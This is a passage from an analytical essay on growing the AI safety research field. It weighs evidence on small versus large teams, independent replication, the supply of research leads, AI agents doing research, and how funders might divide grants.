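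In both cases, experienced researchers lose less time once the newcomers can work alone, and some newcomers can then train others. At 20 percent growth a year, the field of 500 would reach 1,500 in about six years without ever losing more than 2 percent of its experienced researchers' time. It would then be as large as the field that admitted 1,000 people at once, with much less disruption to existing work. Six years may be too long if the research is needed sooner.

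The commenter warned against reckless growth that failed to protect whatever had allowed new ideas to emerge, not against growth itself. They thought a field could be organised to grow much better than alignment was at the time, and the author agreed. At one point the commenter went further and suggested that pressure to conform can cancel out many orders of magnitude of growth. That would count against expansion at any speed, but nothing in the exchange supports an effect so large.

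### Independent teams and replication

Some direct evidence exists on whether teams' independence matters, although it comes from biomedicine. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, collected 51,292 published claims that a particular drug increases or decreases the expression of a particular gene, and compared them with the results of a large programme of automated experiments. A claim replicated if the experiments showed an effect in the same direction, which would happen about half the time by chance.

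Claims backed by more papers were more likely to replicate. Those with the strongest support, from about seven papers on average, replicated 45.5 percent more often than chance would predict. For claims with low support, nearly all of which came from a single paper, the figure was 19 percent.

Danchev and colleagues then looked at who had written the papers, using 2,493 claims that had support from several papers and had produced consistent results in the automated experiments. A community is centralised if a few scientists are authors on many of the papers about a claim, and decentralised if separate teams write them. The odds of replication in the most centralised communities were 0.36 times the odds in the least centralised. For example, if 75 percent of claims from the least centralised communities replicated, about 52 percent from the most centralised would, which is barely better than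 chance.

They also estimate that a widely supported claim from a highly centralised community is about as likely to replicate as a claim that appeared in only one paper. One reason could be that the later papers add little independent evidence. Pairs of papers with shared authors agreed about the direction of an effect 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 88.9 percent for pairs without. Claims also replicated more often when the supporting papers used different methods and cited different earlier work, but centralisation and the amount of support largely accounted for those differences.

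This is an observational study, so independence may not have caused the better results. Outside laboratories might prefer to study effects that appear under many conditions, and those effects would be easier to replicate whoever studied them. Danchev and colleagues adjusted for how much each effect varied across the automated experiments, which partly addresses this concern. Independent groups may also do better because they are often rivals and look harder for one another's mistakes. In that case, funding separate but friendly teams might achieve less than one would expect from the figures.

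New researchers who join the existing circle of co-authors could make a field more centralised, while new teams with their own methods could make it less so. The study is therefore evidence for growing a field through independent teams rather than around one agenda or a few prominent people, and not a reason to keep it small. One drawback of independence is that people who have worked together before tend to be more productive. The study also measured reliability, not originality, and few important claims in AI safety are as easy to check as whether a drug increases the expression of a gene.

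### When researchers learn too quickly from one another

Even researchers who reason correctly can mislead one another if they share every result at once. The philosopher Kevin Zollman illustrates this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) with four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with an old one. They already know how well the old treatment works. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 respectively. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one.

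Suppose the new treatment is better, but by chance both tests go slightly badly. Each result is 1.5 times as likely if the treatment is worse as if it is better, so each one multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 2/3. The most optimistic researcher starts with odds of 0.66 ÷ 0.34, or about 1.94. After both results, those odds fall to 1.94 × 4/9, or about 0.86, which is a probability of 0.46. All four researchers now prefer the old treatment, so they stop testing the new one and cannot discover their mistake.

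In this example, the group has a 16 percent chance of getting two misleading results and abandoning the better treatment. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about the other test, their probability that the new treatment is better would have fallen only to about 0.56, so they would have kept testing it and might have found out that it was better.

Something similar happened in medicine. In 1954, a gastroenterologist who had examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients reported that bacteria could not live in the human stomach. He had used a stain that does not show the relevant bacteria well. Most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria caused stomach ulcers and did not seriously return to it until the late 1970s. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that the idea was right.

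Zollman used computer simulations to compare patterns of communication in small groups. When researchers sat in a ring and heard only from their two neighbours, the group found the better option more often than when everyone heard from everyone. The ring was also much slower, because good results spread as slowly as misleading ones. Among networks of six researchers, those with fewer connections were generally more reliable.

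*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings and found that limiting communication helped only when the problem was especially hard, with few researchers, little data in each round and options of nearly equal quality. Zollman had given the options success rates of 50 and 50.1 percent. When Rosenstock and colleagues raised the better option's rate to 51 percent, the advantage of a six-person ring fell to about two percentage points. At 53 percent it effectively disappeared.

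The advantage also shrank as the community grew. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected community found the better option in 99.1 percent of simulations and the ring found it in all of them. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, while the connected community took 20. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that there are always better ways to improve a community's chances than cutting communication, such as adding researchers or collecting more data. In these models, growth makes a community more reliable.

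The models do count against a whole field moving to one agenda because of a few early results. But keeping researchers apart for too long can also do harm. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, note that whatever keeps a community diverse can delay agreement on a theory that works. Sharing results only at intervals may be a useful middle course. Stafford, in *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)*, describes an experiment in which people saw the rest of their group's solutions only every third round. They explored on their own in between but could still copy good solutions.

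AI safety has some of the features that make limited communication useful, since its evidence is often weak and researchers cannot easily tell which approach is better. But it also has hundreds of researchers, and in the models larger communities need such limits less. Rosenstock and colleagues argue that a real community can rarely know which model settings describe it, so it would be unwise to draw a precise recommendation from the simulations.

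The models also leave out the time and effort that reading takes, which is central to Chu and Evans's argument. A simulated researcher absorbs the results of 99 colleagues immediately and effortlessly, so extra colleagues only bring more evidence. Real researchers have to choose which papers to read, and in a large field there are more good papers they might miss.

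## What limits the number of small teams

A field can add small, independent teams only if it has people to lead them. Ryan Kidd, who helps run the training programme MATS, made this argument in *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023), a memo listing points for discussion. He thought the field should run more projects in parallel, in organisations that stay small. He thought the main obstacle was a shortage of research leads, researchers who can choose a direction and supervise others in pursuing it.

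### Leads and contributors

Kidd argued for parallel work mostly because of time and uncertainty. If very capable AI arrives soon, existing teams may not have time to try one idea after another. Researchers also disagree about how to approach alignment, so he wanted several agendas that would fail for different reasons. He wanted organisations to stay small because they lose focus when they outgrow their ability to manage research. That claim is about management, so it could be true however the dispute over the disruption index is resolved.

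A research contributor, such as an engineer who builds and runs experiments, can do useful work on a project someone else designed. A lead also needs a worked-out view of how AI could cause harm and how the research would help prevent it. Kidd thinks this matters because alignment researchers get little clear feedback on whether their work is useful. Some of their work could also make AI more capable, and a new kind of AI system can make an agenda out of date.

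Kidd describes contributors as a "serial bottleneck" and leads as a "parallel bottleneck". Another contributor may help a team finish its current project sooner, while another lead allows the field to start a new one.

Suppose a field has 120 teams of five, and 200 more researchers join. If 40 of them can lead, and each takes four contributors, they form 40 teams of five. If only ten can lead and everyone still gets a place, they form ten teams of twenty. The field grows from 600 people to 800 in both cases, but it ends up with 160 teams averaging five people in the first case and 130 teams averaging about 6.2 in the second.

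With only ten new leads, the field could keep its teams at five by hiring 50 people and turning away the other 150. Or each lead could run four teams of about five contributors, giving 40 teams again, each with a quarter of a lead's attention. Whether growth produces small teams therefore depends heavily on how many newcomers can lead.

Kidd's evidence for a shortage is a handful of cases. Redwood Research shrank partly because it could not train or hire enough research managers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had paused hiring for a long time, then hired five people immediately after one researcher joined. Kidd also noted that few alignment organisations had started despite enormous interest, though a lack of money could explain that too.

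Courses can train many contributors at once because they rely on tutors in ordinary machine learning, who are plentiful. Kidd argues that leads develop best through close work with an experienced researcher and a group of peers. If so, the field needs leads to train more leads, which limits its growth rate more than its eventual size. If no leads left and each trained one new lead every four years, the number of leads would grow by about 19 percent a year, close to the 21 percent that McAleese estimated for technical researchers.

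### The case for more organisations

In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn started instead with the people whom existing organisations were turning away. He had recently founded an organisation himself, Apollo Research, and said the piece was "certainly biased". He guessed that there were between two and 20 times as many suitable candidates as places. The low figure covers people who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the high one also includes those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. He had no solid method for this estimate, and its upper end assumes that mentors are available, though Kidd thought they were scarce.

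Hobbhahn argued that funding new organisations would have a very low opportunity cost, even if more than half of them failed. Most of the people they hired would otherwise be unable to work on AI safety, and some might take jobs making AI more capable. If an organisation closed, its staff could take what they had learned to another one.

This is convincing for contributors who have no other way into the field, but less so for leads. If a lead leaves a team of five to found an organisation and nobody can replace them, the field gains one team but loses another. Hobbhahn recognised that people with the relevant experience usually worked at large AI companies and rarely left to start anything. He answered that people can learn to lead by doing it. He knew many people without leadership experience who he thought could run an agenda for three to ten people, perhaps starting by replicating or extending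 other groups' work.

One comment on the post supports his claim about unused talent. A machine learning engineer who had led a team in industry wrote that alignment organisations had repeatedly turned them down over a year and a half. The engineer had research ideas and wanted to start an organisation, and later added that the post had led to a good job.

Other commenters raised drawbacks that Hobbhahn had left out. Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at Open Philanthropy who mainly funded technical safety research, wrote that new organisations often brought complications, especially when their founders were young and inexperienced. She set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person's doctorate. Evaluating a new organisation also took up scarce time that she could have spent assessing other grants.

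Another commenter asked why salaries were so high if there were so many good candidates. This was probably because there were many contributors but few leads. Someone else worried that each additional independent organisation increased the risk that dangerous information would leak or that people would accidentally advance AI capabilities. They preferred sub-organisations fully controlled by a larger one. That would keep teams small but remove much of their independence, which was one of Kidd's reasons for wanting more of them.

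### Mentors, hiring and founders since 2023

Many more people have founded organisations since then, as McAleese's 2025 list shows. MATS reports that it has supported over 500 researchers since late 2021 and that around 10 percent of its alumni have co-founded organisations or research teams, more than 30 in total. Apollo is one of them, and MATS quotes Hobbhahn as saying it "almost certainly would not have happened" without the programme.

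These figures suggest that a training programme can produce founders as well as contributors. But MATS publishes them to attract applicants, and it selects people who might have founded something anyway. Its 2025 alumni survey is not a neutral check either, because the 123 respondents chose to take part and were disproportionately successful, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*.

MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and their answers support Kidd's account of the shortage. MATS's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* reports that technical organisations lacked senior people to supervise newcomers, even when they had money to hire. They therefore relied on recommendations from trusted colleagues and looked for researchers who needed almost no supervision. Some interviewees said a three-month fellowship was too short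 to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision.

The interviews record impressions rather than measurements, and MATS, which asks for donations, has an interest in showing that mentoring is scarce. According to the interviews, mentoring was not the limit at some large organisations, which could have supervised more people but could not hire them because of internal limits on headcount.

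In a later essay, *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd put more weight on founders and training programmes than on research leads as such. He wrote that applications to MATS were growing 2.2-fold a year for mentors and 1.8-fold for fellows, while deployed research talent grew only 1.25-fold. At that rate, deployed talent would grow about sixfold in eight years, well short of the 10- to 100-fold growth he wanted for the field.

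Those figures show applications to mentor rising faster than applications to be mentored, which is some evidence against a shortage of mentors, but an application does not show that someone can supervise well. A MATS cohort also takes a lot of senior people's time, with about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows. In 2026, MATS moved to three cohorts a year to expand its capacity.

*Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org*, published in April 2026, still describes the field as "at least partly bottlenecked by a lack of orgs". Kidd suggested the web page that it announces, so the description isn't independent confirmation of his view.

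Kidd and Hobbhahn were probably each right about part of the problem. The interviews support Kidd's claim that capable supervisors are scarce, and the new organisations show that more people were able to found one than had done so by 2023. Nobody has counted the field's research leads, so the number of small teams it could support today is unknown.

### What it costs to divide a field

Every organisation needs someone to handle payroll, contracts and accounts. Suppose one person can do this for up to 20 researchers. Forty organisations of five researchers would need 40 administrators, but ten organisations of 20 would need only ten. If each of those ten contained four teams of five, the field would still have 40 small teams. A field can therefore avoid much of the duplicated administration by putting several teams under one employer, without making the teams larger.

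An established organisation, such as the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, can also manage a new one's money and paperwork. After talking to people at several existing organisations, one commenter on Hobbhahn's post decided that expanding them was harder than it looked. The commenter had previously preferred expansion because these organisations already had managers and operations staff. Large organisations take longer to change direction, and damage to one project's reputation can affect the rest.

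Computing power is harder to share between small organisations. In 2023, Hobbhahn estimated that an organisation with less than about $50 million could not train a model close to the frontier. Much safety research needs far less. A five-person team could afford the main experiments in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which gave each training method about 30 minutes on one data-centre chip and used models with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

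The same study also includes an experiment on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which an outside team could not repeat without Anthropic's help. The people MATS interviewed said that researchers outside the frontier companies cannot study how to build safety methods into production systems. Such work would suffer most if the field consisted entirely of small independent employers.

Dividing a field also makes it harder for researchers to know what others are doing. Forty teams form 780 possible pairs, compared with 45 for ten teams, so two groups can easily run the same failed experiment without finding out. Chen and colleagues tested a similar situation with five AI agents working in parallel on one problem. When the agents couldn't read one another's results, they achieved 17.1 percent of the possible improvement instead of 23.3 percent. Each condition was a single run, and people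 don't share results the way agents do, so this is only a hint of how much poor communication might hinder research.

### Building large-scale science from small groups

In a forum essay, a basic scientist proposed a way for AI safety to gain the advantages of scale without merging its small groups. The essay is about "big science", research that needs more money and equipment than a single group can provide. Governments have sometimes organised such research from the top around one goal, as the United States did when it built the atomic bomb. In other cases, scientists pooled their resources and then asked governments for support, as with large telescopes and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The author preferred the scientist-led approach because a government might commit the whole field to the wrong goal.

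The proposal starts with small collaborations between basic scientists, applied researchers and people who work on governance. Each group would address a narrow problem, such as one assumption in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), and develop a common vocabulary for it. Groups working on related problems could then do the same together, and so on at larger scales. The author calls this structure "fractal" because the same kind of collaboration appears at every level, from a single group to the whole field. With enough groups, governments might fund shared computers and data and help arrange access to companies' models.

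A telescope is a better model than CERN for how small safety teams could share computing resources. Many small teams can book time on the same telescope and publish separately, whereas CERN's largest experiments produce papers with thousands of authors. If safety teams could book computing time in a similar way, they would not have to join a large organisation to get it.

But shared computers would not produce more research leads. The proposal might even worsen the shortage, since each group would need someone who understood more than one discipline. A large facility can also take money from small projects. In the 1990s, prominent physicists who studied solids and liquids testified to Congress against a giant particle accelerator, partly because they feared it would leave their own field underfunded, and the government cancelled it. The author accepts that universities are unlikely to organise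 this way at present, and thinks governments are more likely to lead any big science for AI safety.

### Counting AI agents

The number of researchers is a weaker measure of research capacity when AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, do much of the work. In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on its own use of agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February.

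"Leads" here means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. That is much less than Kidd expects of a research lead, who also decides which tasks are worth doing. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

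Most of these agents were probably not doing safety research. In one week of July, safety work received about 12 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI-driven research and development. If the 30,000 agents were divided in the same proportion, about 3,600 would be working on safety, or 90 for each of the 40 technical safety staff in McAleese's 2025 estimate. This calculation is very rough, because safety's share of agents may differ from its share of computing power, and the staff estimate is old and probably low.

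Adding 3,600 agents to a field of 600 people would not give a useful measure of its size, because a company can start or stop thousands of agents in minutes and many are copies of the same model. Agents also fail O'Leary and colleagues' test of team membership, which requires shared responsibility and reward. But if agents are left out, two fields of 600 people could do vastly different amounts of research.

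#### What the agents did in tests

Chen and colleagues gave five Claude agents up to 48 hours to reduce each of ten known failures in AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested them on a small model and shared the results. For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

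The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck contributed to it. Still, an agent cost only about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips used for training, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost $960, less than a day's pay for one researcher.

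Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea did not improve their results. So on these problems, the agents could do a contributor's job and part of a lead's. But people had already chosen the failures and the tests that defined success. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to research where success is hard to measure, which is where Kidd thought leads mattered most.

Five agents are also not equivalent to five independent teams. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods they proposed used the same basic technique, and for power seeking, 95 percent did. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature on each problem. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment in which nine agents worked on training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. Without assigned directions, those agents also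 converged on a few approaches. Giving each a different direction kept their work more varied and produced better results.

Chen and colleagues found no such benefit when they gave five agents different human ideas, so it is unclear when assigned variety helps. One difference is that their agents all read the same literature survey before starting. Either way, a thousand agents on one model could easily share a mistake that a thousand people would not all make.

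#### Why leads may become scarcer

If agents can do most of what contributors do, the number of teams will depend even more on the number of leads. If only ten of the 200 newcomers are leads, agents might replace many of the 190 contributors, but still only ten people could set a direction and judge the results. Wen and colleagues think the main constraint in alignment research is already moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If review takes a tenth of a project's time, agents that did everything else instantly could make the project at most ten times as fast.

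The organisations that MATS interviewed expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. They had found that junior engineers often accept badly designed AI-written code that senior engineers would catch, and someone has to rewrite it later. Many also expected researchers who create new agendas to become more valuable. These forecasts deserve some caution, because when a reader asked how well MATS's 2024 report had predicted demand, MATS had not formally checked. If they are right, the supply of leads could shrink, since most leads presumably started in the junior jobs that may disappear.

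### Whether three people with many agents are a small team

If three researchers direct 60 agents and publish a paper under their own names, a citation study would count them as a team of three. Whether the paper is likely to resemble the work of other three-person teams depends on why small teams produced more disruptive work, if they did.

If small teams have an advantage because three people can agree on an unusual idea more easily than 30 can, adding AI agents may not change much. The three people still make the decisions, and the agents have no careers or reputations to protect. The study of prestige gaps between first and last authors suggests that hierarchy is what matters, and in that case agents might not change much either.

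Another possibility is that small teams try new ideas because they don't have the resources for the large experiments that extend existing work. Agents would remove that constraint, and three people might choose the projects that teams of 30 used to choose. The agents' tendency to use well-known methods could make this more likely. A team that can test 150 variations of an established technique in two days has less reason to look for a different one. But it could also test a strange idea with few resources before anyone else took the idea seriously.

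Team size may also matter for AI agents. Anthropic reports that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents. The experiment did not measure disruption, but it suggests that a person directing 60 agents may produce different work than a person directing one.

The citation studies do not show which of these effects is stronger, because almost all of their data come from years before agents could do research. Adding newer papers to the same databases would not be enough, since an author list does not show how many agents worked on a paper. Researchers would need to record how each team used agents and then wait for citations. Lin, Li and Wu found that the relationship between team size and disruption changed direction only after about ten years, so papers published in 2026 might not give a clear answer until the mid-2030s.

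## What the distinction implies for funders

A funder who wants to increase AI safety research capacity must decide how much to spend in total, how many grants to make, how large each grant should be, and how widely to spread the money across research agendas. The first three decisions constrain one another because the total budget equals the number of grants times the average grant. A funder with $12 million who makes 12 grants gives $1 million on average. How widely to spread the money is a separate decision, since those 12 grants could support anywhere from one agenda to 12.

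Evidence about team size is relevant to how many grants a funder should make and how large each should be. It does not bear directly on how much to spend in total, because a funder convinced that teams of five do better research than teams of ten can act on that belief with $1 million or $100 million.

| Evidence | Total budget | Number of grants | Size of each grant | Spread of agendas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
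| How disruptive small and large teams are | no | yes | yes | no |
| What large and small grants or groups produce | no | yes | yes | no |
| How many people can lead research | sets a limit | yes | partly | no |
| Whether large fields neglect new ideas | yes | partly | no | partly |
| How likely the teams are to share a mistake | no | partly | no | yes |
| How serious and how hard the problem is | yes | no | no | partly |

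Evidence about team size applies only loosely even to the number and size of grants, because a single grant to an organisation can pay for a dozen teams, and one team can depend on three grants. A funder who makes many small grants may be paying for small parts of large projects.

### Sixty researchers for $12 million

Suppose a funder has $12 million a year, enough for 60 researchers at $200,000 each. The funder could support one organisation of 60, twelve independent teams of five with different agendas, or twelve such teams with the same agenda. All three options fund the same number of researchers, so an argument that the field is too large or too small applies equally to each.

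If the small-teams finding holds, it favours twelve independent teams of five over an organisation whose 60 employees all work on one project. It gives no reason to prefer the independent teams to an organisation that contains twelve teams of five. It also doesn't help the funder choose between twelve teams that share one agenda and twelve that each have their own, because the teams have five members in both cases.

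However, separate employers cost more to administer than a single organisation. If, as the previous section assumed, one administrator costs $100,000 a year and can serve up to 20 researchers, twelve employers need twelve administrators, at a total cost of $1.2 million a year, which would pay for six researchers. One organisation with the same number of researchers needs only three administrators, who cost $300,000.

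| Arrangement | Administrators | Researchers left | Agendas |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | 3 | 58.5 | one or several |
| Twelve independent teams, different agendas | 12 | 54 | 12 |
| Twelve independent teams, same agenda | 12 | 54 | 1 |

Funding separate employers therefore means 4.5 fewer researchers, and each remaining researcher would have to be about 8 percent more productive to make up for it. That loss seems worth accepting if independence brings in ideas that a single director would have rejected, but it is a waste if the twelve teams do what twelve teams in one building would have done.

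Choosing different agendas has no such overhead, and its value depends on how long the funder is willing to wait. In the earlier example of teams that share an assumption, which used invented numbers, the assumption behind an agenda has a 10 percent chance of being true. If it is true, each team has a 2 percent chance of a breakthrough each year. Ignoring the overhead for simplicity, twelve teams with one agenda have a 2.2 percent chance of at least one breakthrough in the first year. The chance for twelve teams with unrelated agendas is only slightly higher, at 2.4 percent.

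After ten years, the chance of at least one breakthrough is 9.1 percent with one agenda and about 20 percent with twelve. However long the work continues, that chance cannot exceed 10 percent with one agenda or about 72 percent with twelve unrelated ones. The expected number of breakthroughs over the ten years is 0.24 in both cases, but with a single agenda they would tend to come together or not at all.

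A funder with good judgement could still do better by concentrating on one agenda. Teams with a common agenda can share software and check one another's results. If one agenda's assumption had more than about a 24 percent chance of being true, against 10 percent for each of the others, putting all twelve teams on it would also give the higher chance of success over ten years. This calculation depends on whether a funder can tell that one agenda is more than twice as promising as the rest. Few funders should be confident that they can, given how much AI safety researchers disagree.

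### What the small-teams researchers recommend

James Evans, a co-author of the 2019 study, told funders in the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech* to act like a venture capitalist rather than a big bank and fund "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts". He expected most of these to fail but thought the chance of a major success would be higher. According to the same article, some questions, such as those physicists study with the Large Hadron Collider, still need one massive collaboration.

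His advice is about how to divide money. Nothing in it suggests giving science less, and funding many small efforts could easily require more. He also recommends both that efforts be small and that teams be disconnected, and these recommendations rest on different evidence. The 2019 study bears on size, but it did not measure whether teams were connected to one another. Support for disconnected teams comes from other work, such as the study of replication in biomedicine.

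The venture capital comparison also works less well for AI safety because the field has no equivalent of a start-up's sales to show which ideas are working. A funder who backs twelve unusual ideas may not know after three years where the next grant should go.

In Physics World's *Avoid large groups to be a disruptive scientist* (2019), Jason Owen-Smith, a sociologist whose earlier work provided the basis for the disruption index, said that funders should identify and support smaller teams in diverse settings. Pierre Azoulay of MIT, who was not involved in the study, wanted to end a "collaboration fetish" in which funders make grants conditional on working together. Azoulay's point does not depend on the disruption index. If researchers choose for themselves when to collaborate, they can form large teams only for projects that need them.

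In their preprint, Wu and colleagues recommended that governments, companies and non-profit funders support the role of small teams. In the published version, they more cautiously ask the same funders to investigate that role, and they say that science policy should aim for a diversity of team sizes. The weaker wording has held up better, since critics now attribute much of the finding to the length of reference lists. The July 2026 blog post *Small teams disrupt?* describes another challenge, a preprint in which Bili Zheng and Jianhua Hou argue that how a collaboration is organised matters more than its size. If they are right, funders who choose teams by size are using the wrong criterion.

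Mirta Galesic of the Santa Fe Institute suggested another explanation to The Conversation. An unconventional idea may begin with a few people and attract more money and scientists once it survives early tests. Small teams would then do more disruptive work because they work on ideas at an earlier stage, not because they are small. A funder who believed this would make small first grants, then much larger ones to the projects that did well. A permanent limit on team size would stop good ideas from getting the people they need.

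### Small teams with government grants

The 2019 study also gives funders reason to doubt that funding small teams will produce disruptive research. In the preprint, Wu and colleagues looked at papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from large government agencies. They found that small teams with this funding were "indistinguishable from large teams" in their tendency to develop existing ideas. A summary in the preprint's supplement even describes the funded small teams as less disruptive than funded large ones.

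The published paper reports the same result with more data but omits the stronger claim. Wu and colleagues analysed 477,702 papers from 2004 to 2014 that acknowledged at least one of five public funders in the United States, Europe, China, Germany and Japan. These papers had an average disruption score of −0.0024, at about the 31st percentile of all papers from the period. Disruptive papers with three or fewer authors were about half as common among papers funded by the US National Science Foundation as among comparison papers with no recorded funding. This could be because the foundation funds fewer small teams, because the small teams it funds are less disruptive, or both.

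Both versions offer the same three explanations, and each would call for a different remedy:

- Reviewers may be conservative and reject the most unusual proposals. A funder could respond by letting individual reviewers champion a project that the others dislike.
- Applicants may expect conservative reviewers and propose safer work than they would like to do. Changing the reviewers would not help until applicants believed that the change was real.
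- A team may lock itself into the plan that it promised to carry out, even after finding something more interesting. Here the remedy is to let grantees change direction.

Wu and colleagues did not test which explanation is right. A funder could test the third fairly cheaply by letting a random half of its small teams abandon their original plans. Citations would take years to show a difference, so the funder would probably need experts to judge the work without knowing which teams had that freedom.

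Another, simpler explanation is that funded and unfunded researchers do different kinds of work. A theorist who needs only time and a library can write a paper without a grant, but someone who wants to extend a known experiment needs equipment. Comparing papers from the same journals and years, as Wu and colleagues did, only partly removes this difference. The comparison group is also imperfect, because the Web of Science began recording funding systematically only in 2008. Some older papers with no recorded funding must have had some, which would make the two groups look more similar than they were.

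The result shows that many public agencies have funded small teams without getting unusually disruptive papers, as the index measures disruption, but it does not show that grants make small teams less disruptive. An AI safety funder who copied those agencies' application forms and review panels would have little reason to expect a different outcome.

### Large grants or many small ones

*Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) tested whether large grants give better value than small ones. It covered 374 university researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution who received grants from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council in 2002. It compared each researcher's grant money over four years with the number of papers they published, the citations to those papers, the citations to their most-cited paper, and their number of highly cited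 papers.

They modelled the relationship as

I = a × Fᵇ

where I is a researcher's impact, F is the funding and b shows how quickly impact rises with money. If b is 1, doubling a grant doubles the impact, so dividing the budget differently makes no difference to the total. If b is 0.5, doubling a grant raises impact by only about 41 percent, while giving the same extra money to a second, similar researcher would raise the total by 100 percent. Large grants are the better choice only if b is greater than 1.

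Most of the estimates of b were below 1. For citations to a researcher's best-known paper, b was 0.57 in animal biology, 0.79 in chemistry and 0.58 in ecology. For the number of highly cited papers, it was between 0.22 and 0.43. The relationships were also weak, with funding explaining 3 to 28 percent of the differences between researchers.

Funders can learn most from comparing one researcher who has a large grant with two researchers who each have half as much. Fortin and Currie calculated that the richer researcher's best paper would receive, on average, 14 percent fewer citations than the pair's best paper. The pair would also produce 20 percent more highly cited papers. Funding two people gives two chances of finding someone exceptional, and researchers with similar grants differed so much that the second chance was worth more than the extra money.

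Only seven of the 12 main estimates of b were significantly below 1. None of the three for total citations was, and the one for chemistry was 1.14. The abstract describes impact per dollar as lower for large grants, but the discussion has a more careful description, that it is constant or decreasing.

Because panels chose the size of each grant, researchers with larger grants may also have differed from the others in ways that weren't measured. The true effect of money would be even weaker than estimated if panels gave more to better scientists, but it could be stronger if they gave more to people with expensive projects. Comparing the same researchers at two times avoids part of this problem, and those whose grants rose did not publish more afterward, on average. Researchers' earlier output was the best predictor of their later output, regardless of changes in their funding. A funder might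 therefore do well to choose people with good records, but might be wrong to expect their output to rise in proportion to their funding.

Unlike AI safety grants, these grants covered supplies, students and fieldwork for professors who already had university jobs. Halving such a grant means fewer students or less fieldwork, whereas halving a grant that pays an independent safety researcher's salary may lead the researcher to take another job. The study therefore applies better to professors who might add a safety project than to small non-profits, and it doesn't support making grants too small to live on. Even in Canada, there were signs that increasing a grant made no visible difference until it reached about $16,000 to $25,000 a year.

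#### Reviews of the evidence

In *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2020) screened 3,567 articles and examined 92 closely to find out whether funders should concentrate money on a few elite scientists or divide it among many. Writing in Research Professional News, they described the results as "not clear-cut" and said that many of the studies had conceptual problems. They also noted that in Denmark the proportion of women rises as the size of researchers' grants falls, so how funders divide money affects who does research as well as how much gets done.

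*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* gives reasons for concentrating money. A small number of scientists produce a large share of important work, and past performance is a good guide to future performance. Very small groups may lack the exchange of ideas that leads to breakthroughs. Some tools, such as telescopes and supercomputers, are useful only if they are fully funded. This last reason clearly applies to safety research that needs a lot of computing, unless small teams can share the computers.

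A researcher's track record is a less useful guide for funders in AI safety than in chemistry, because much of the field has joined within the last few years and someone with two years' experience has little record to judge. Concentrating money on people with proven success would mostly favor those who joined first.

### Larger groups or more group leaders

A funder may also have to choose between expanding an existing group and helping someone start a new one. In *Research groups*, Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015) asked biologists who led groups at British universities how many people worked for them, then counted the papers each leader had published in the previous five years. The sample included 398 leaders, about 14 percent of those contacted, and their groups averaged 7.3 members, including the leader.

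Larger groups published more, but not in proportion to their size. When a group doubled in size, its papers rose by only about half (the exponent, in the same kind of formula that Fortin and Currie used, was 0.57). In a simpler model that fitted the data well, the number of papers over five years was about

10.1 + 1.9 × (members other than the leader)

By this formula, ten people publish about 27 papers if they work as one team under one leader, and about 35 in total, or 30 percent more, if they work as two teams of five, each with its own leader.

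For funders, the reason small groups produced more papers per person matters more than the percentage difference. Cook and colleagues looked for signs that large groups become inefficient and found none, since each extra member added about as many papers as the one before. Small groups did better per person because a larger share of their members were leaders, and leaders were associated with about five times as many papers as anyone else. A funder who took this literally would try to increase the number of leaders and not worry much about group size.

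The answer also depends on what leaders cost. If an ordinary member costs less than about a fifth as much as a leader, expanding existing groups produces more papers per pound. Cook and colleagues doubted that the gap in pay was that wide in Britain, so they recommended more groups. They added that hiring more leaders would probably lower the average quality of leaders. The formula does not account for this, because it assumes that the next leader resembles the present ones. The warning is especially relevant to AI safety, which is already short of research leads.

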